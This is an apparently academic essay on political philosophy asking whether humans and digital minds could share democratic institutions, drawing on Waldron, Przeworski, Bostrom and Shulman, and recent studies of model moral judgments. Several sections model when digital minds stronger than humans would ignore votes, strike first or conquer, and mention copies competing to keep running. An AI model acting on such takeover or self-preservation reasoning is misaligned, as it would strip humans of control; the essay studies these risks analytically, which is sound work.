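Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise a similar doubt about artificial persons and Rawls's circumstances of justice. Even an AI system with no more than human abilities could easily split into many agents and last indefinitely, so they leave open whether it would be roughly equal to a human. Artificial persons would still need some of the resources that humans use, such as power for data centres, but the overlap might be too small to make the two groups depend on each other. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think artificial persons could cooperate on fair terms. They are less sure that artificial persons would need to, and cite Aristotle's remark that gods have no need to live in a city.

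The doubt challenges Hume's assumption that humans need society. In "Some farther reflections concerning justice and injustice", a section of the *Treatise*, he calls society "absolutely necessary for the well-being of men". In the *Enquiry*, he imagines humans who do not need it. Each can survive and reproduce alone, and none has any dealings with the others. He concludes that such a solitary being would be as incapable of justice as of conversation.

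In Hume's story, people don't need one another and have no contact. A digital mind might need nothing that humans produce but still have contact with them, since it could use the same power grid and network cables and compete for the same building land. Aristotle's gods could ignore the city's laws because they lived elsewhere. If a god lived in the city, the citizens would want rules for its conduct, even if the god wanted no rules for them.

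Hume also considered unequal neighbours of this kind, in the passage on rational creatures too weak to make humans feel their resentment. These creatures live "intermingled with men", but Hume says their dealings with humans would not amount to society. There would be "absolute command on the one side, and servile obedience on the other", and the creatures would keep their possessions only as long as humans allowed it.

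Hume's verdict is consistent with Waldron's first condition. Absolute command is one way to give a whole population a single rule, and Hume says only that the stronger side would have no use for restraints on its own conduct. The creatures are in the same position as the occupied town. If Waldron is right, they have a claim to a say in the rules because they are rational and have views about how everyone should live, though Hume would deny them any such claim.

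Hume also gives two examples of inequality that was less secure than it looked. Europeans, he writes, felt so superior to the people of the Americas that they imagined themselves in this position and threw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity. And although men acting together have always been strong enough to keep women in subjection, women can commonly "break the confederacy" and share in the rights of society. The second example is relevant to any polity that seems to have a strong side and a weak one. Shulman and Bostrom note that some digital minds could differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. Some might have more in common with humans than with other digital minds, and a group that can dominate only while it stays united may need its weaker neighbours as allies.

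### Living side by side

Waldron (2011), in *The Principle of Proximity*, gives another reason why a side that does not need a common decision might still belong in one. He argues that people should form political communities with those who live near them, especially those they would otherwise be likely to fight. The usual alternative is to join with people who share one's language, religion or culture. Waldron takes his principle from Hobbes and Kant. People have their most frequent and varied conflicts with those who are, in Kant's phrase, "unavoidably side by side". They need a state to manage these many entangled disputes, though law alone can regulate a dispute between distant parties.

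The principle suits a mixed polity better than its rival does, because it does not require the members to resemble or trust one another. It also makes reaching a common decision a duty rather than a felt need. The political theorist David Miller explains in *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination* that for Kant this duty does not depend on consent. People who cannot avoid interacting must submit to a common legal authority, because otherwise nobody's property would be secure, and they may force unwilling people to join. A digital mind that could not avoid living alongside humans would have to join even if it could do better alone, so Kant's answer covers the one-sided case, where the value of going alone is 4. Humans may be unable to force a much stronger neighbour to join, but a neighbour that refused would still be failing in a duty, even if refusing were a sensible choice.

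It is harder to say whom a digital mind lives beside. It might run in Iceland, keep its backups in Chile and spend all its time managing a hospital in Lagos. *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), a chapter in a book on who should have a say in democratic decisions, removes much of this difficulty. It argues that physical nearness was only ever a rough sign that people would interact often, deeply, on many matters and with near certainty. These four features give people an interest in one another's choices, and today they often hold between people who live far apart. By this standard, the digital mind belongs with the people of Lagos. Shulman and Bostrom likewise point out that people may have closer social ties to the AIs that work for them as assistants and advisers than to humans on the other side of the world.

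The chapter adds an argument from efficiency. Neighbours could negotiate each dispute as it arose, but if disputes keep recurring, standing rules take less time and effort, just as an employer can save money by signing long-term contracts instead of hiring new labourers each morning. This argument may be weaker for digital minds, which could perhaps settle thousands of small disputes a second with almost no effort. But humans would have another reason to want standing rules, because in case-by-case bargaining the side that can more easily walk away usually gets more. The chapter also makes clear that efficiency shows only who should live under the same rules. The case for giving those people votes depends on the further premise that people should have a say in the rules that govern them, much as Waldron's argument depends on equal respect.

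Nearness is also a limited guide to political boundaries because it is a matter of degree. *Putting proximity in its place* points out that it therefore cannot divide the world into separate peoples, though it can guide the internal arrangements of existing states. Miller agrees that nearness does not settle who belongs together. People on small islands separated by wide seas would know who their neighbours were, but on a continent each settlement runs into the next, and Kant's argument implies only that people should live under some state, not which one.

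Miller thinks this gap is serious because, if nearness is enough to justify a common state, it is hard to explain what is wrong with a colonial power that respects its subjects' rights, or with a country that annexes its neighbour and offers everyone citizenship. Kant compared a state to a tree with its own roots, which nobody may graft onto another. A community of digital minds could build data centres throughout a small human country and then cite the principle of proximity as grounds for absorbing it.

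Miller's remedy is for a self-governing people to share a culture as well as a government. Nationalists argue that a shared identity gives people enough trust in one another to accept decisions they oppose, and Miller thinks democrats should concede something to this view. A shared culture would be hard to achieve between humans and digital minds, but perhaps not impossible. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that an AI trained on a vast body of human writing could understand the human point of view better than humans would understand the AI's. If so, digital minds might feel at home in human culture long before humans adapted to theirs.

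### Separate orders linked by treaty

If humans and digital minds do not need a common government, they could have separate ones. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether the two groups would share a constitution or deal with each other under something like Rawls's "law of peoples", his account of justice between societies. They also ask whether a human could opt into the constitution for artificial persons, or an artificial person into the one for humans, but they do not try to answer these questions. Hume and Kant offer older models of separate governments dealing with each other. Hume thought that when separate societies deal with each other for mutual advantage, the rules of justice extend to those dealings. Kant, as Miller reports, wanted independent states to form a league that would settle their disputes peacefully. He rejected a single world state because he thought it would become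 a despotism and end in "the graveyard of freedom".

A treaty would appeal to whichever side would be in the minority, because it would need that side's agreement, whereas a common legislature could outvote that side every time. Shulman and Bostrom describe a division of resources that might suit a treaty, in which digital minds would get 99.99% of everything and humans would get 0.01%. Someone who cared only about the total amount of well-being would find this almost as good as giving digital minds everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world so much richer than it is now. Both sides would do well, and they might never need to vote on the shares.

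Shulman and Bostrom think such a bargain would be harder to keep than to design. Once digital minds outnumbered and outpaced humans, something would have to stop them from breaking it. Treaties are also hardest to get where humans would need them most. If going alone is worth 4 to digital minds, they will not sign a treaty unless humans compensate them, and the terms will depend on what Rawls called threat advantage.

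Separation also works better for some matters than for others. Each side could set its own limits on new minds if it had its own power supply, but on a shared grid, every copy that one side made would use electricity that the other might want. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to work as administrators, factory workers and personal assistants. Humans and digital minds under different legal systems would then work together in offices, factories and homes, and somebody would have to decide which law applied if an assistant under one system leaked the secrets of an employer under the other. A treaty could create a joint commission to settle such questions and revise its rulings as circumstances changed. The commission's members would need to make common decisions and would probably disagree about them, so they would themselves be in Waldron's circumstances of politics.

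Even separating would require humans and digital minds to make common decisions. They would have to agree on where the border ran, which power stations each side kept, and which side emulations of human brains belonged to.

*Proximity Principle, Adieu* suggests that people affected by only some of a state's laws could vote on those laws and no others, much as federal systems give different levels of government authority over different matters. Humans and digital minds could likewise share authority over the grid, the creation of new minds and the law of contracts, and govern themselves separately in everything else. This fits the evidence better than full union or full separation, because the need for common decisions varies so much from one matter to the next.

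### Acting together as an achievement

The need for a common decision, as described so far, is practical and disappears when one side can do better alone. Latham-Gambi thinks it involves more than this. He considers the need to act together the more fundamental of Waldron's two conditions, and says it includes a commitment to settling certain matters as one community. This commitment requires people to see some affairs as everyone's business, judge them by the public good, and ask what they should do together.

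He supports this with *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 case in which New York's highest court had to decide whether a man who had murdered his grandfather could inherit under the victim's will. The judges all thought that justice required he get nothing, but they disagreed about what the law said. If law served only to settle disagreements about justice, they would have had no reason to consult it. They consulted it because it was the community's common position. Citizens can therefore owe the law respect even when it creates a dispute instead of ending one.

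Latham-Gambi also objects to Waldron's example of a dissenting citizen who asks why others made the decision and she did not. By starting with her question, Waldron assumes that she and the others already form a community that decides such things together. A mixed society could not assume this. A digital mind that had never thought of itself as sharing a public life with humans would ask what their laws had to do with it, rather than why it had no vote on them.

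Michelon (2008), in *Politics, Practical Reason and the Authority of Legislation*, draws a related contrast between two views of politics. On the first, politics is an efficient way for people to pursue their interests against one another. On the second, it is a shared effort to reason about what to do, including which ends are worth pursuing, in which participants recognise one another as competent to reason. A digital mind that could get everything it wanted alone would have no use for the first kind of politics, but it might still have a reason to take part in the second if it regarded humans as worth reasoning with. Michelon favours the second view but does not offer a full argument against the first, and he accepts that real politics contains both.

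Latham-Gambi concludes that the circumstances of politics differ from the circumstances of justice. Scarcity and limited kindness are facts, and nobody has a duty to preserve them so that justice will still have a purpose. By contrast, a sense of common purpose among people who disagree has to be achieved. It can decay, and citizens have good reason to protect it. Institutions help to create it. For example, Sinn Féin, the Irish republican party, refuses to take its seats in the British Parliament because it does not accept the United Kingdom as a legitimate political community. But it takes part in the government of Northern Ireland, because the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 set up a smaller community that both republicans and unionists could accept for their own reasons.

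This example is encouraging for a mixed society because the two sides in Northern Ireland began with very little trust, but both had to go on living there. Latham-Gambi's account sets a stricter condition than Waldron's definition, because sharing a power grid would not be enough to put humans and digital minds in the circumstances of politics. On this account, the need for common decisions also depends less on what each side could get alone, since people can value governing themselves together even when they could do better apart. But a digital mind might not value this at all, and telling it that political community is precious would not give it a reason it could recognise.

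Developers might be able to supply the missing commitment. Shulman and Bostrom suggest ensuring that a large majority of digital minds have good lives and are motivated to uphold the norms that protect humans, including when they design their successors. They also ask whether it is wrong to engineer a mind's preferences so that it will consent. Few people object when parents and schools teach children to respect existing institutions, but many would object to instilling that respect by editing children's genes. A digital mind engineered to uphold these norms would feel the need for common decisions that Waldron describes. But humans could not cite that feeling as evidence that the arrangement was good for the digital mind, because they would have engineered the feeling.

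## Whether their disagreement would last, and of what kind it must be

Waldron's second condition, disagreement about what the common decision should be, might fail if every digital mind shared its makers' views. Developers who could engineer a digital mind's feelings could engineer its opinions too. The condition might also fail if digital minds reasoned well enough to end moral disputes, or if they had nothing that a human would recognise as an opinion about justice.

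### Conflict and disagreement

Latham-Gambi separates disagreement from conflict. Two people who each intend to take the last biscuit are in conflict, but they disagree only if each thinks that he or she ought to have it or has a right to it. To disagree, they must share a concept, such as the concept of a right, and apply it differently.

Latham-Gambi limits political disagreements to those about what "we" should do as a community because, he points out, Waldron's definition, taken literally, would also cover a cricket team arguing about its batting order.

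In the contract dispute, humans do better under rule A and digital minds under rule B. If nothing else divides them, argument cannot move either side, because each is right about which rule suits it. But if humans think A is fairer and digital minds think B is, one side may be mistaken, and its members can change their minds. A human might come to think it unjust to hold a copy liable for a contract that another copy broke. The forty digital minds who lost every vote to sixty humans would then need to persuade only eleven of those humans to win a majority.

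A clash of interests also fits Waldron's argument badly. His fourth premise says that the group owes equal respect to each member's view, and wanting a biscuit is not a view about who should have it. A vote might still be a fair way to settle such a clash, but that would need a different argument. In practice, clashes of interests and disagreements are hard to separate, because people tend to think that the rule that benefits them is fair. But Waldron's 2006 article quotes Rawls's remark that it is unrealistic to attribute all differences on such matters to ignorance, perversity or rivalry for power and money.

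In the same article, Waldron assumes that most members of the society are committed to individual and minority rights. Two people can disagree about whether the law should ban racist hate speech while both accept that free speech is central to the question, because they have different conceptions of the same right. Waldron says his case against judicial review may not hold where an assumption like this fails, so it depends on people already agreeing about a good deal.

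### Minds that argue about justice as humans do

The second condition is easiest to meet if digital minds argue about justice as humans do. They might accept that nobody should be held responsible for what someone else did, and then disagree with humans, and with one another, about what this implies for copies of a digital mind. It is less clear that the disagreement would last. If moral questions have right answers, and digital minds reason better than humans, they might find the answers and end the argument.

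Waldron gives a reason to doubt this in *The Irrelevance of Moral Objectivity* (1992), an essay he later reworked as a chapter of *Law and Disagreement*. Moral realists hold that some moral judgments are true and others false, whatever anyone believes, and anti-realists deny this. Waldron argues that the existence of moral facts would not help justify judicial review. Without moral facts, a judge who overrules a legislature would be imposing a mere preference. If they exist, the judge is imposing a belief about them, but legislators and voters have beliefs about them too. Murray (2019), in *Philosophy and Constitutional Theory*, quotes his conclusion that, without a way to tell which belief is more accurate, overruling the public "still seems arbitrary and undemocratic".

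Waldron contrasts morality with science. Two chemists who disagree about a melting point can heat a sample, and both will accept what the thermometer shows. Waldron finds no comparable test in moral theory, where believing that there is a fact of the matter gives people no way to proceed when they disagree about what it is.

Murray thinks this argument undermines itself. Realists have proposed many methods for finding moral truth, so Waldron presumably means that none of them works. That is a serious charge against realism, and most realists would reject it, so Waldron would be taking a side in the debate he calls irrelevant. Murray allows that Waldron could claim only that moral facts are out of reach, leaving open whether they exist, but finds this hard to reconcile with some of Waldron's other work.

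Murray also considers interpreting a successful method as one that actually ends disagreement. He objects that this standard of justification defeats itself, since many people reject it. But the second condition requires only that people go on disagreeing, so it doesn't need a standard of justification. People will go on disagreeing as long as they accept no common method, even if one of them already has the right one.

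Lasting disagreement would not show that there are no right answers. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, reviews several arguments from disagreement against moral realism and concludes that some clearly fail and others raise challenges realists may be able to meet. Humans and digital minds could therefore disagree indefinitely while each side reasonably believed that the other was wrong.

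In the 2006 article, Waldron adds the proviso that the truth about rights is not so evident that nobody could reasonably deny it. Digital minds might test this proviso. Bostrom and Shulman describe how AI could produce wide agreement about facts. Each person would trust some authority that could verify that a particular AI system was honest, and the verified systems would all give the same answer. Bostrom and Shulman expect more difficulty with ethics, religion and politics. For example, if the systems rejected a religion's factual doctrines, its believers might demand AI built to share those doctrines.

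Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that better-informed citizens might argue less about facts, so that politics would be more about conflicts of value and interest. In a dispute about limits on copying, AI systems might establish how fast the digital population would grow without settling whether a digital mind has a right to descendants. This would narrow the dispute to a question of the kind that Waldron thinks people have no agreed way to answer.

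### Minds with no concept of justice

Some digital minds might not share enough with humans to disagree with them. Suppose a digital mind ranks laws only by how much computation they save, and has no concept of anyone deserving or owing anything. It supports rule B because B is quicker to apply, while humans support rule A because they think it fairer. Both could be right, since B might be quicker and A fairer. By Latham-Gambi's test, the two sides are in conflict but do not disagree, so the second condition fails.

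But the concept they share need not be justice. If the digital mind also asks which rule everyone should follow, and gives saving computation as its reason for choosing B, it disagrees with humans about what "we" should do, much as a strict utilitarian disagrees with a defender of rights. If the digital mind only reports what it wants, humans can bargain with it or restrain it, but they have no question to debate with it.

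Waldron's 2006 argument covers fewer cases than this, because he treats people who reject rights altogether as outliers. A polity in which half the members rejected rights would fall outside his core case, even if those members joined in every public debate.

Humans might also find it hard to tell whether a digital mind had a conception of justice, since they could mistake an unfamiliar conception for the absence of one. They would have a motive for this mistake, because they would have to give equal respect to the mind's views only if it had some.

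Current AI models are not this foreign, at least in the reasons they give. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral cases to human annotators and seven models. The three strongest models matched the majority human verdict on 88 to 89% of the cases. For everyday actions they judged wrong, people and models also chose their reasons from a list of ten principles, such as avoiding harm and keeping promises. The researchers scored the overlap between two sets of reasons from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). Pairs of people averaged 0.42, and pairs of a person and a model averaged 0.35.

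Machidon and colleagues stress that models and people reach the same verdicts for different reasons, but by this measure people differ from one another almost as much as they differ from models. The list also gave everyone the same vocabulary, and the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer.

### Many copies with one opinion

A million copies of one digital mind might give the same answer to every public question. They would then have among themselves what Latham-Gambi calls political consensus, where people happen to hold the same view. A community of only these copies might need common decisions, but without disagreement it would not be in the circumstances of politics. A polity that also included humans still could be, because the copies might all disagree with some or all of the humans. How many votes the copies' shared opinion should carry is a separate question.

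The copies might not agree for long, even if they started with the same principles. One could spend years running a hospital and another running a bank. Rawls's "burdens of judgment" are the ordinary difficulties that lead conscientious people to different conclusions even after free discussion. They include differences in life experience, and Waldron extends the idea to disagreements about justice. Copies that lived different lives would soon face the same difficulties.

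Identical values can also produce conflict without disagreement. Bostrom and Shulman note that AIs with "non-indexical" goals, which do not refer to whoever has them, can be copied to create a population with the same motives. Copies that all wanted to end malaria would be on the same side. If each copy instead wanted to keep itself running, they would compete for the last available server, though they might agree that drawing lots was the fair way to allocate it.

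### How alike AI models' answers are now

Models from different developers could also end up with the same opinion if their training was similar enough. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, tested ten American and Chinese models on 3,000 situations drawn from requests for advice on Reddit. Each situation came with four actions expressing different values, such as security, tradition or benevolence. The researchers counted how often each model chose each of ten values. The models' value profiles had a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00 for every pair, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern. Among 47 Americans, the correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

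This comparison probably makes the models look more uniform than they are. Each person answered only about 110 questions and each model answered thousands, so chance had more effect on the human profiles. Two models could also choose security equally often but in different situations.

Models agree less consistently when researchers compare their verdicts case by case. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 moral scenarios to five models and recorded their yes-or-no verdicts. The models were unanimous on 79 scenarios, but on the other 21 they agreed about as often as chance would predict. Agreement on those 21 was low partly because Madur selected them for the models' disagreement, but most were cases that moral philosophers also dispute. The models therefore differed on the kind of question that a legislature might have to settle.

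Madur also tested whether reasoning makes models agree more. When the five models used their reasoning modes, working through each problem before answering, the average number of agreeing pairs on the disputed scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. The lowest possible number is 4, because the answers were yes or no. The rise suggests some convergence, but the sample was small and the result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

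Models' political answers depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a policy questionnaire that Swiss election candidates also answer. Leading models from 19 families scored 92.3 out of 100 for agreement with one another, while Swiss members of parliament from the same party scored 88.6. Barmettler then asked a smaller group of leading models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums, using summaries from the official voters' booklets. GPT-5.4 matched the actual result on 47 and Grok 4.20 on 29, so they must have voted differently at least 18 times.

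The models' apparent politics shifted too. They were generally closest to the left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but most were closest to centrist or centre-right parties on the referendums. Barmettler also put the referendums to the models in each of Switzerland's four national languages. GPT-5.4's votes were consistent across languages 98% of the time, compared with 50% for a Mistral model.

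A vote that changes with the language looks more like a response to wording than a conviction. But Barmettler cites research in which models kept their original stance on up to 95% of topics when researchers argued against it. Huang, Madur and Barmettler all collected short answers to separate questions, and none tested whether a model would defend a view for months or when doing so put it at a disadvantage. Their results are therefore weak evidence of whether future digital minds would have lasting convictions, or how varied those would be.

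### Minds built to agree or to defer

A mind that defers to humans may still disagree with them. Latham-Gambi notes that people who accept a binding common standard do not give up their own opinions. A civil servant can carry out a policy while thinking it wrong, and a digital mind could do the same. The second condition holds if the mind has its own opinion about what the community should do, however obedient it is.

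Humans disagree with one another, so a digital mind built to agree with humans has to agree with particular humans. Suppose humans are evenly split over whether anyone may pause a digital mind without its consent. Developers could build digital minds to take one side, to copy their owners' views, or to have no opinion. In each case the humans would still disagree and still need a law on pausing. A polity of humans and agreeable digital minds would therefore remain in the circumstances of politics, and people could also disagree about which opinions developers may build in.

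A faction that decided this alone could create supporters for its side of every later dispute. Waldron objects to people choosing a procedure to get the results they want, and this faction would be choosing the voters for the same reason.

Agreement is also difficult to build into models. Some developers write specifications that set out the principles their models should follow. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two worthwhile values. The models' answers diverged widely on more than 70,000 of them. The researchers designed the requests to be hard, so this proportion is weak evidence of how often models would diverge in ordinary use. But they also asked three models to judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's published specification,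 and any two agreed only about 70% of the time.

Waldron makes a similar point about bills of rights. Their provisions bear on disputes such as how to treat hate speech but do not settle them, because the drafters used bland wording to get around existing disagreements. Digital minds that all accepted one charter might still need a procedure for deciding what it required.

If developers solved this problem and every human and digital mind held the same opinions, how they came to agree would determine whether politics had become unnecessary or disagreement had only been hidden. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulation that a company creates from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tries to make her safe with techniques that include confinement, surveillance and changes to her goals. They argue that such treatment could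 easily wrong a being that merits moral consideration, though they do not claim that aligning one ethically is impossible. If Emma had opposed a law and supported it only after the company changed her goals, her support would hide a real disagreement, because the company would have removed her objection without answering it.

If a mind holds the approved opinions from the start, no one has to remove an earlier objection. Bostrom and Shulman think designing AIs to have specific motivations is not generally wrong, though some ways of doing it may be. Such a mind could agree sincerely, but if it can change its mind, a new argument may end the agreement, and the community will then need a way to decide. If it can't change its mind, counting its support for a law would amount to counting its designers' views a second time.

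People need not preserve disagreement for its own sake, and Latham-Gambi wants citizens to protect their sense of common purpose instead. If argument convinced everyone that slavery was wrong, a community would have no reason to want the dispute back. Waldron praises the British practice of giving the leader of the opposition an official role, because it shows that criticism of the government is acceptable. If a mixed polity built all its digital minds to agree, none of them could fill that role, and it would be harder to find out whether their agreement would withstand argument.

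## Why the stronger side would accept losing a vote

As long as humans and digital minds disagree and settle matters by voting, one side will sometimes lose. If the losing side is also the stronger one, it could ignore the result. A duty to comply would not guarantee that it does. A general who loses an election to a shopkeeper, for example, ought to hand over the presidential palace but might refuse to leave.

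Waldron's argument answers the first question. Political scientists who start from the second question often conclude that democracy does depend on rough equality. If they are right, a polity of humans and digital minds could still meet both of Waldron's conditions and yet be unable to keep voting.

### Elections as a substitute for fighting

In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), Przeworski defends a deliberately minimal idea of democracy as a system in which competitive elections select the rulers. He thinks its main merit is that it lets people change governments without bloodshed.

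He begins by replacing the election with a coin toss. The government stays on heads and goes on tails. The winners take more than half of whatever there is to share and toss the coin again when their term ends. Citizens have no way to reward good government, yet both sides may still prefer to obey the coin. The losers could gain in the short run by rebelling, but waiting is worth more if they have a good enough chance of winning a later toss. The winners could gain by refusing to toss again, but they might provoke a rebellion. The arrangement lasts if each side expects to do better under it than by fighting.

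If both sides knew how a war would end, they could skip the coin toss too and divide everything in proportion to their strength. Przeworski replies that no contract could cover every situation. Someone would have to decide the cases it left open, and whoever did so could use that power to grow stronger and then break the contract. Taking turns keeps either side from holding this power permanently. The problem would be worse in a mixed polity, where new kinds of minds would keep raising cases that no one had foreseen.

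Voting provides information that a coin toss doesn't. If everyone is equally strong, the count shows who would probably win a fight. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet thought that societies had adopted majority rule to keep the peace, by giving authority to those who already had the most force. Przeworski thinks that even where votes no longer measure force, they still show who would rebel and against what, which dictators need secret police to find out.

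In a mixed polity, the vote count might not measure force at all. A hundred digital minds that controlled the power grid might defeat a million humans who outvoted them. The digital minds could still learn from the vote what the humans would resist, unless the humans were afraid to vote honestly. Bas and Stone, in *Probabilistic Democracy*, estimate a model of strategic voters and find that leaders often win re-election because voters fear the conflict that might follow if the leaders lost. Humans who expected digital minds to reject any defeat might likewise vote for whatever the digital minds wanted, and their real opinions would then have no weight even if every ballot counted equally.

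### When complying is worth more than fighting

A single inequality can represent the loser's choice. It simplifies Przeworski's own condition, which compares the value of continuing under democracy with the value of rebellion. A side that has just lost a vote does at least as well by complying if

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* ≥ *qF* − *c*

Here *p* is the stronger side's chance of winning later votes, and *W* and *L* are the values of winning and losing them. Its chance of winning by force is *q*, the value of winning that way is *F*, and the cost of fighting is *c*. A lost fight is worth 0. The examples below set *W* at 10, *L* at 4 and *F* at 12. *F* is higher than *W* because a side that wins by force need not leave anything for the loser.

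| Position of the losing side | *p* | *q* | *c* | Complying | Fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Evenly matched, but outvoted every time | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Stronger | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 7 | 8.6 |
| Far stronger | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1 | 7 | 10.4 |
| Far stronger, and sure to win every later vote | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 10 | 10.4 |

Evenly matched sides readily accept losing a vote, and even a permanent minority, such as the forty digital minds who lose every vote to sixty humans, does slightly better by accepting defeat. But a permanent minority will rebel at lower odds of winning by force. If fighting lowers a side's payoff by 3, a side that expects to lose every vote will rebel once its chance of winning by force passes about 58%, while a side that expects to win half the votes will rebel only once that chance passes 83%.

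A stronger side needs more than an even chance of winning a vote to make complying worthwhile. In the third case, it would have to win more than three votes in four for complying to be worth as much as fighting. In the last case, no voting system could satisfy it, because even winning every election would be worth less to it than taking power.

Przeworski's evidence fits this pattern. In the data he had in the 1990s, democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. They also lasted longer in richer countries. Those with incomes under $1,000 a head had an expected life of about eight years, and none had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976, at $6,055 a head. Wealth might also help a democracy of humans and digital minds survive, but in all of those countries the winners and losers were humans, who could not copy themselves.

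### Humans now, digital minds later

The inequality applies to whichever side is stronger, which for now is humans. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that existing law makes an AI system the property of the company that created it. The company may copy, alter or delete the system, and the police and the courts will side with the company if anyone interferes.

If humans gave digital minds the vote and then lost a ballot on whether owners could delete such minds, the humans could easily cancel the result by taking the vote away. Salib and Goldstein doubt that humans would reliably honour rights that required them to give something up, and cite factory farming as evidence of how little people will sacrifice for other creatures. Digital minds would have good reason to wonder how long they would keep the vote.

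If digital minds became the stronger side, humans would have the same worry, and one human lifetime might span a very long period of digital history. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars and revolutions came as often in digital minds' subjective time as they have in human history, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them to reach old age. In a society that ran a thousand times faster than ours, an upheaval that used to come once a century would come about every five weeks. Even a stronger side with a 99% chance of respecting the vote in any given year would have only about an even chance of doing so for seventy years in a row.

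Digital minds would also be unusually tempting to conquer. Bostrom and Shulman note that an army that massacres a human population destroys the country's production, whereas an attacker who hacks or replaces a digital population can leave the hardware intact and keep what it produces. So *F* in the inequality is higher when the victims are digital, whether the attackers are humans or other digital minds.

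The period when power is shifting may be the most dangerous. Salib and Goldstein describe the "Thucydides Trap", in which a party that is strong now but expects to weaken has a reason to attack while it can. Some historians explain the Peloponnesian War and the First World War this way. Suppose humans have a 60% chance of winning a fight today and would lose 1 in the fighting. Fighting is then worth 6.2 to them, and sharing power through elections is worth 7. But if they think there is a one-in-eight chance that digital minds will later abolish elections and leave them with nothing, sharing power is worth only about 6.1. That doubt is enough to make humans fight now, and digital minds that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first.

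### What a moral reason adds

Waldron offers the stronger side a reason to comply that does not depend on these numbers. If equal respect requires the group to decide by majority vote, it requires this of a side with a 95% chance of winning by force as much as of a side with a 5% chance. If the stronger side ignores a vote, the weaker side can therefore object that it was denied equal respect, not just that it was unlucky.

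Przeworski does not accept that voting creates a duty to obey the result. He agrees with the legal theorist Hans Kelsen that the majority's right to prevail does not follow merely from nobody counting for more than anybody else. Kelsen is right about the logic, which is why Waldron also needs the premise that each view should have the greatest equal weight. Przeworski also knew of no evidence that taking part in a vote makes people more willing to comply with the result.

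This second objection shows that Waldron's argument does not explain why anyone strong enough to ignore a vote would be moved by the reason he gives. It does not refute him, because people can have a duty that they routinely ignore.

We can use the inequality to calculate how much the stronger side would have to care about respecting the vote. In the fourth case in the table, fighting is worth 10.4 and complying is worth 7, so the side would comply if it valued respecting the vote at 3.4 or more. Such a motive is plausible among humans. Przeworski told the European Center for Populism Studies, in *Professor Przeworski*, that people adhere very strongly to the possibility of choosing who governs them. But someone can value choosing the government without valuing the other side's right to choose it.

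A digital mind might have this motive too. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think an AI system could have a sense of justice, one of the two capacities they require for personhood. They do not expect it to appear spontaneously as models improve. Developers would probably have to design and train a system to have it, and it would have to be robust and stable. If they succeeded, a digital mind might respect votes more reliably than most humans do. But whoever could install a sense of justice might also be able to remove it, so the weaker side would want to know who could alter the system.

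A moral reason can also help keep the stronger side from overturning a vote without persuading everyone on that side. The inequality treats each side as one player, but a side made up of many individuals can split. If a third of an army thinks it wrong to overturn an election, the generals are less likely to succeed, and even officers with no scruples may decide to obey. Przeworski marvels that in democracies people with guns obey people without them, and such divisions may partly explain this.

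Copies of a digital mind might not split so easily. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies would act as a single decision-maker if they had identical goals and could coordinate. If one copy thought it acceptable to ignore a vote, the others probably would too, and there would be no dissenting officers to stop them. A strong side whose members had different values would be safer for everyone else, even if some of those values were worse.

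### Weale and equality of power

The political theorist Albert Weale makes rough equality of power part of justice itself. In *Democratic Justice and the Social Contract* (2013), he asks what rules self-interested people would negotiate for their mutual advantage. He bases his answer on real small societies studied by the political economist Elinor Ostrom, whose members manage a shared resource under rules they make themselves. Matravers, in *Justice and Constructivism*, reports that for Weale a social contract is just when its rules reflect the members' approximately equal power, which means that no group is so dominant that it can get what it wants without compromising.

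By this standard, a polity with one overwhelmingly strong side could hold votes without producing just rules. The stronger side would not need to compromise, and the weaker side would accept whatever it could get. Weale admits that few societies meet his condition.

But Weale also thinks justice requires the more powerful to treat the less powerful "as though they were equally powerful". Castiglione notes in *The logic of social cooperation for mutual advantage* that Weale's sense of justice includes attention to the claims of people who have no power. This brings Weale close to Waldron, since the strong would owe the weak something the weak could not force them to give.

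Matravers doubts that Weale is entitled to this requirement. If justice comes from bargaining for mutual advantage, equality should be a result of the bargain, but Weale seems to have assumed it from the start. The philosopher David Gauthier accepted the harsher conclusion that animals, the unborn and some severely disabled people may fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage. In a society where digital minds did all the useful work and had nothing to fear, ordinary humans might fall outside it too.

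Matravers therefore looks for reasons that would lead a self-interested strong party to treat the weak as equals. One is that the losers in an unfair agreement will resent it and look for a chance to overturn it. He concedes that this fails if the inequality is so large that they never get the chance. Another is that people in complex societies depend on one another in ways that are easy to overlook. He recalls arguing with the political philosopher Brian Barry that if moral arguments did not move rich countries to care about poverty, the spread of suitcase nuclear weapons might give them a selfish reason to do so. Similarly, humans who could sabotage chip factories would give digital minds a selfish reason not to ignore them, even if they could not defeat the digital minds.

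A stronger side that might later become the weaker one also has reason to prefer rules that protect the weak. This reason applies to humans more than to almost any group in history, since they now hold more power than digital minds but may well lose that advantage. In the Thucydides Trap, humans would respond to the expected shift in power by attacking, whereas here the same expectation gives them reason to set up fair procedures while they still can.

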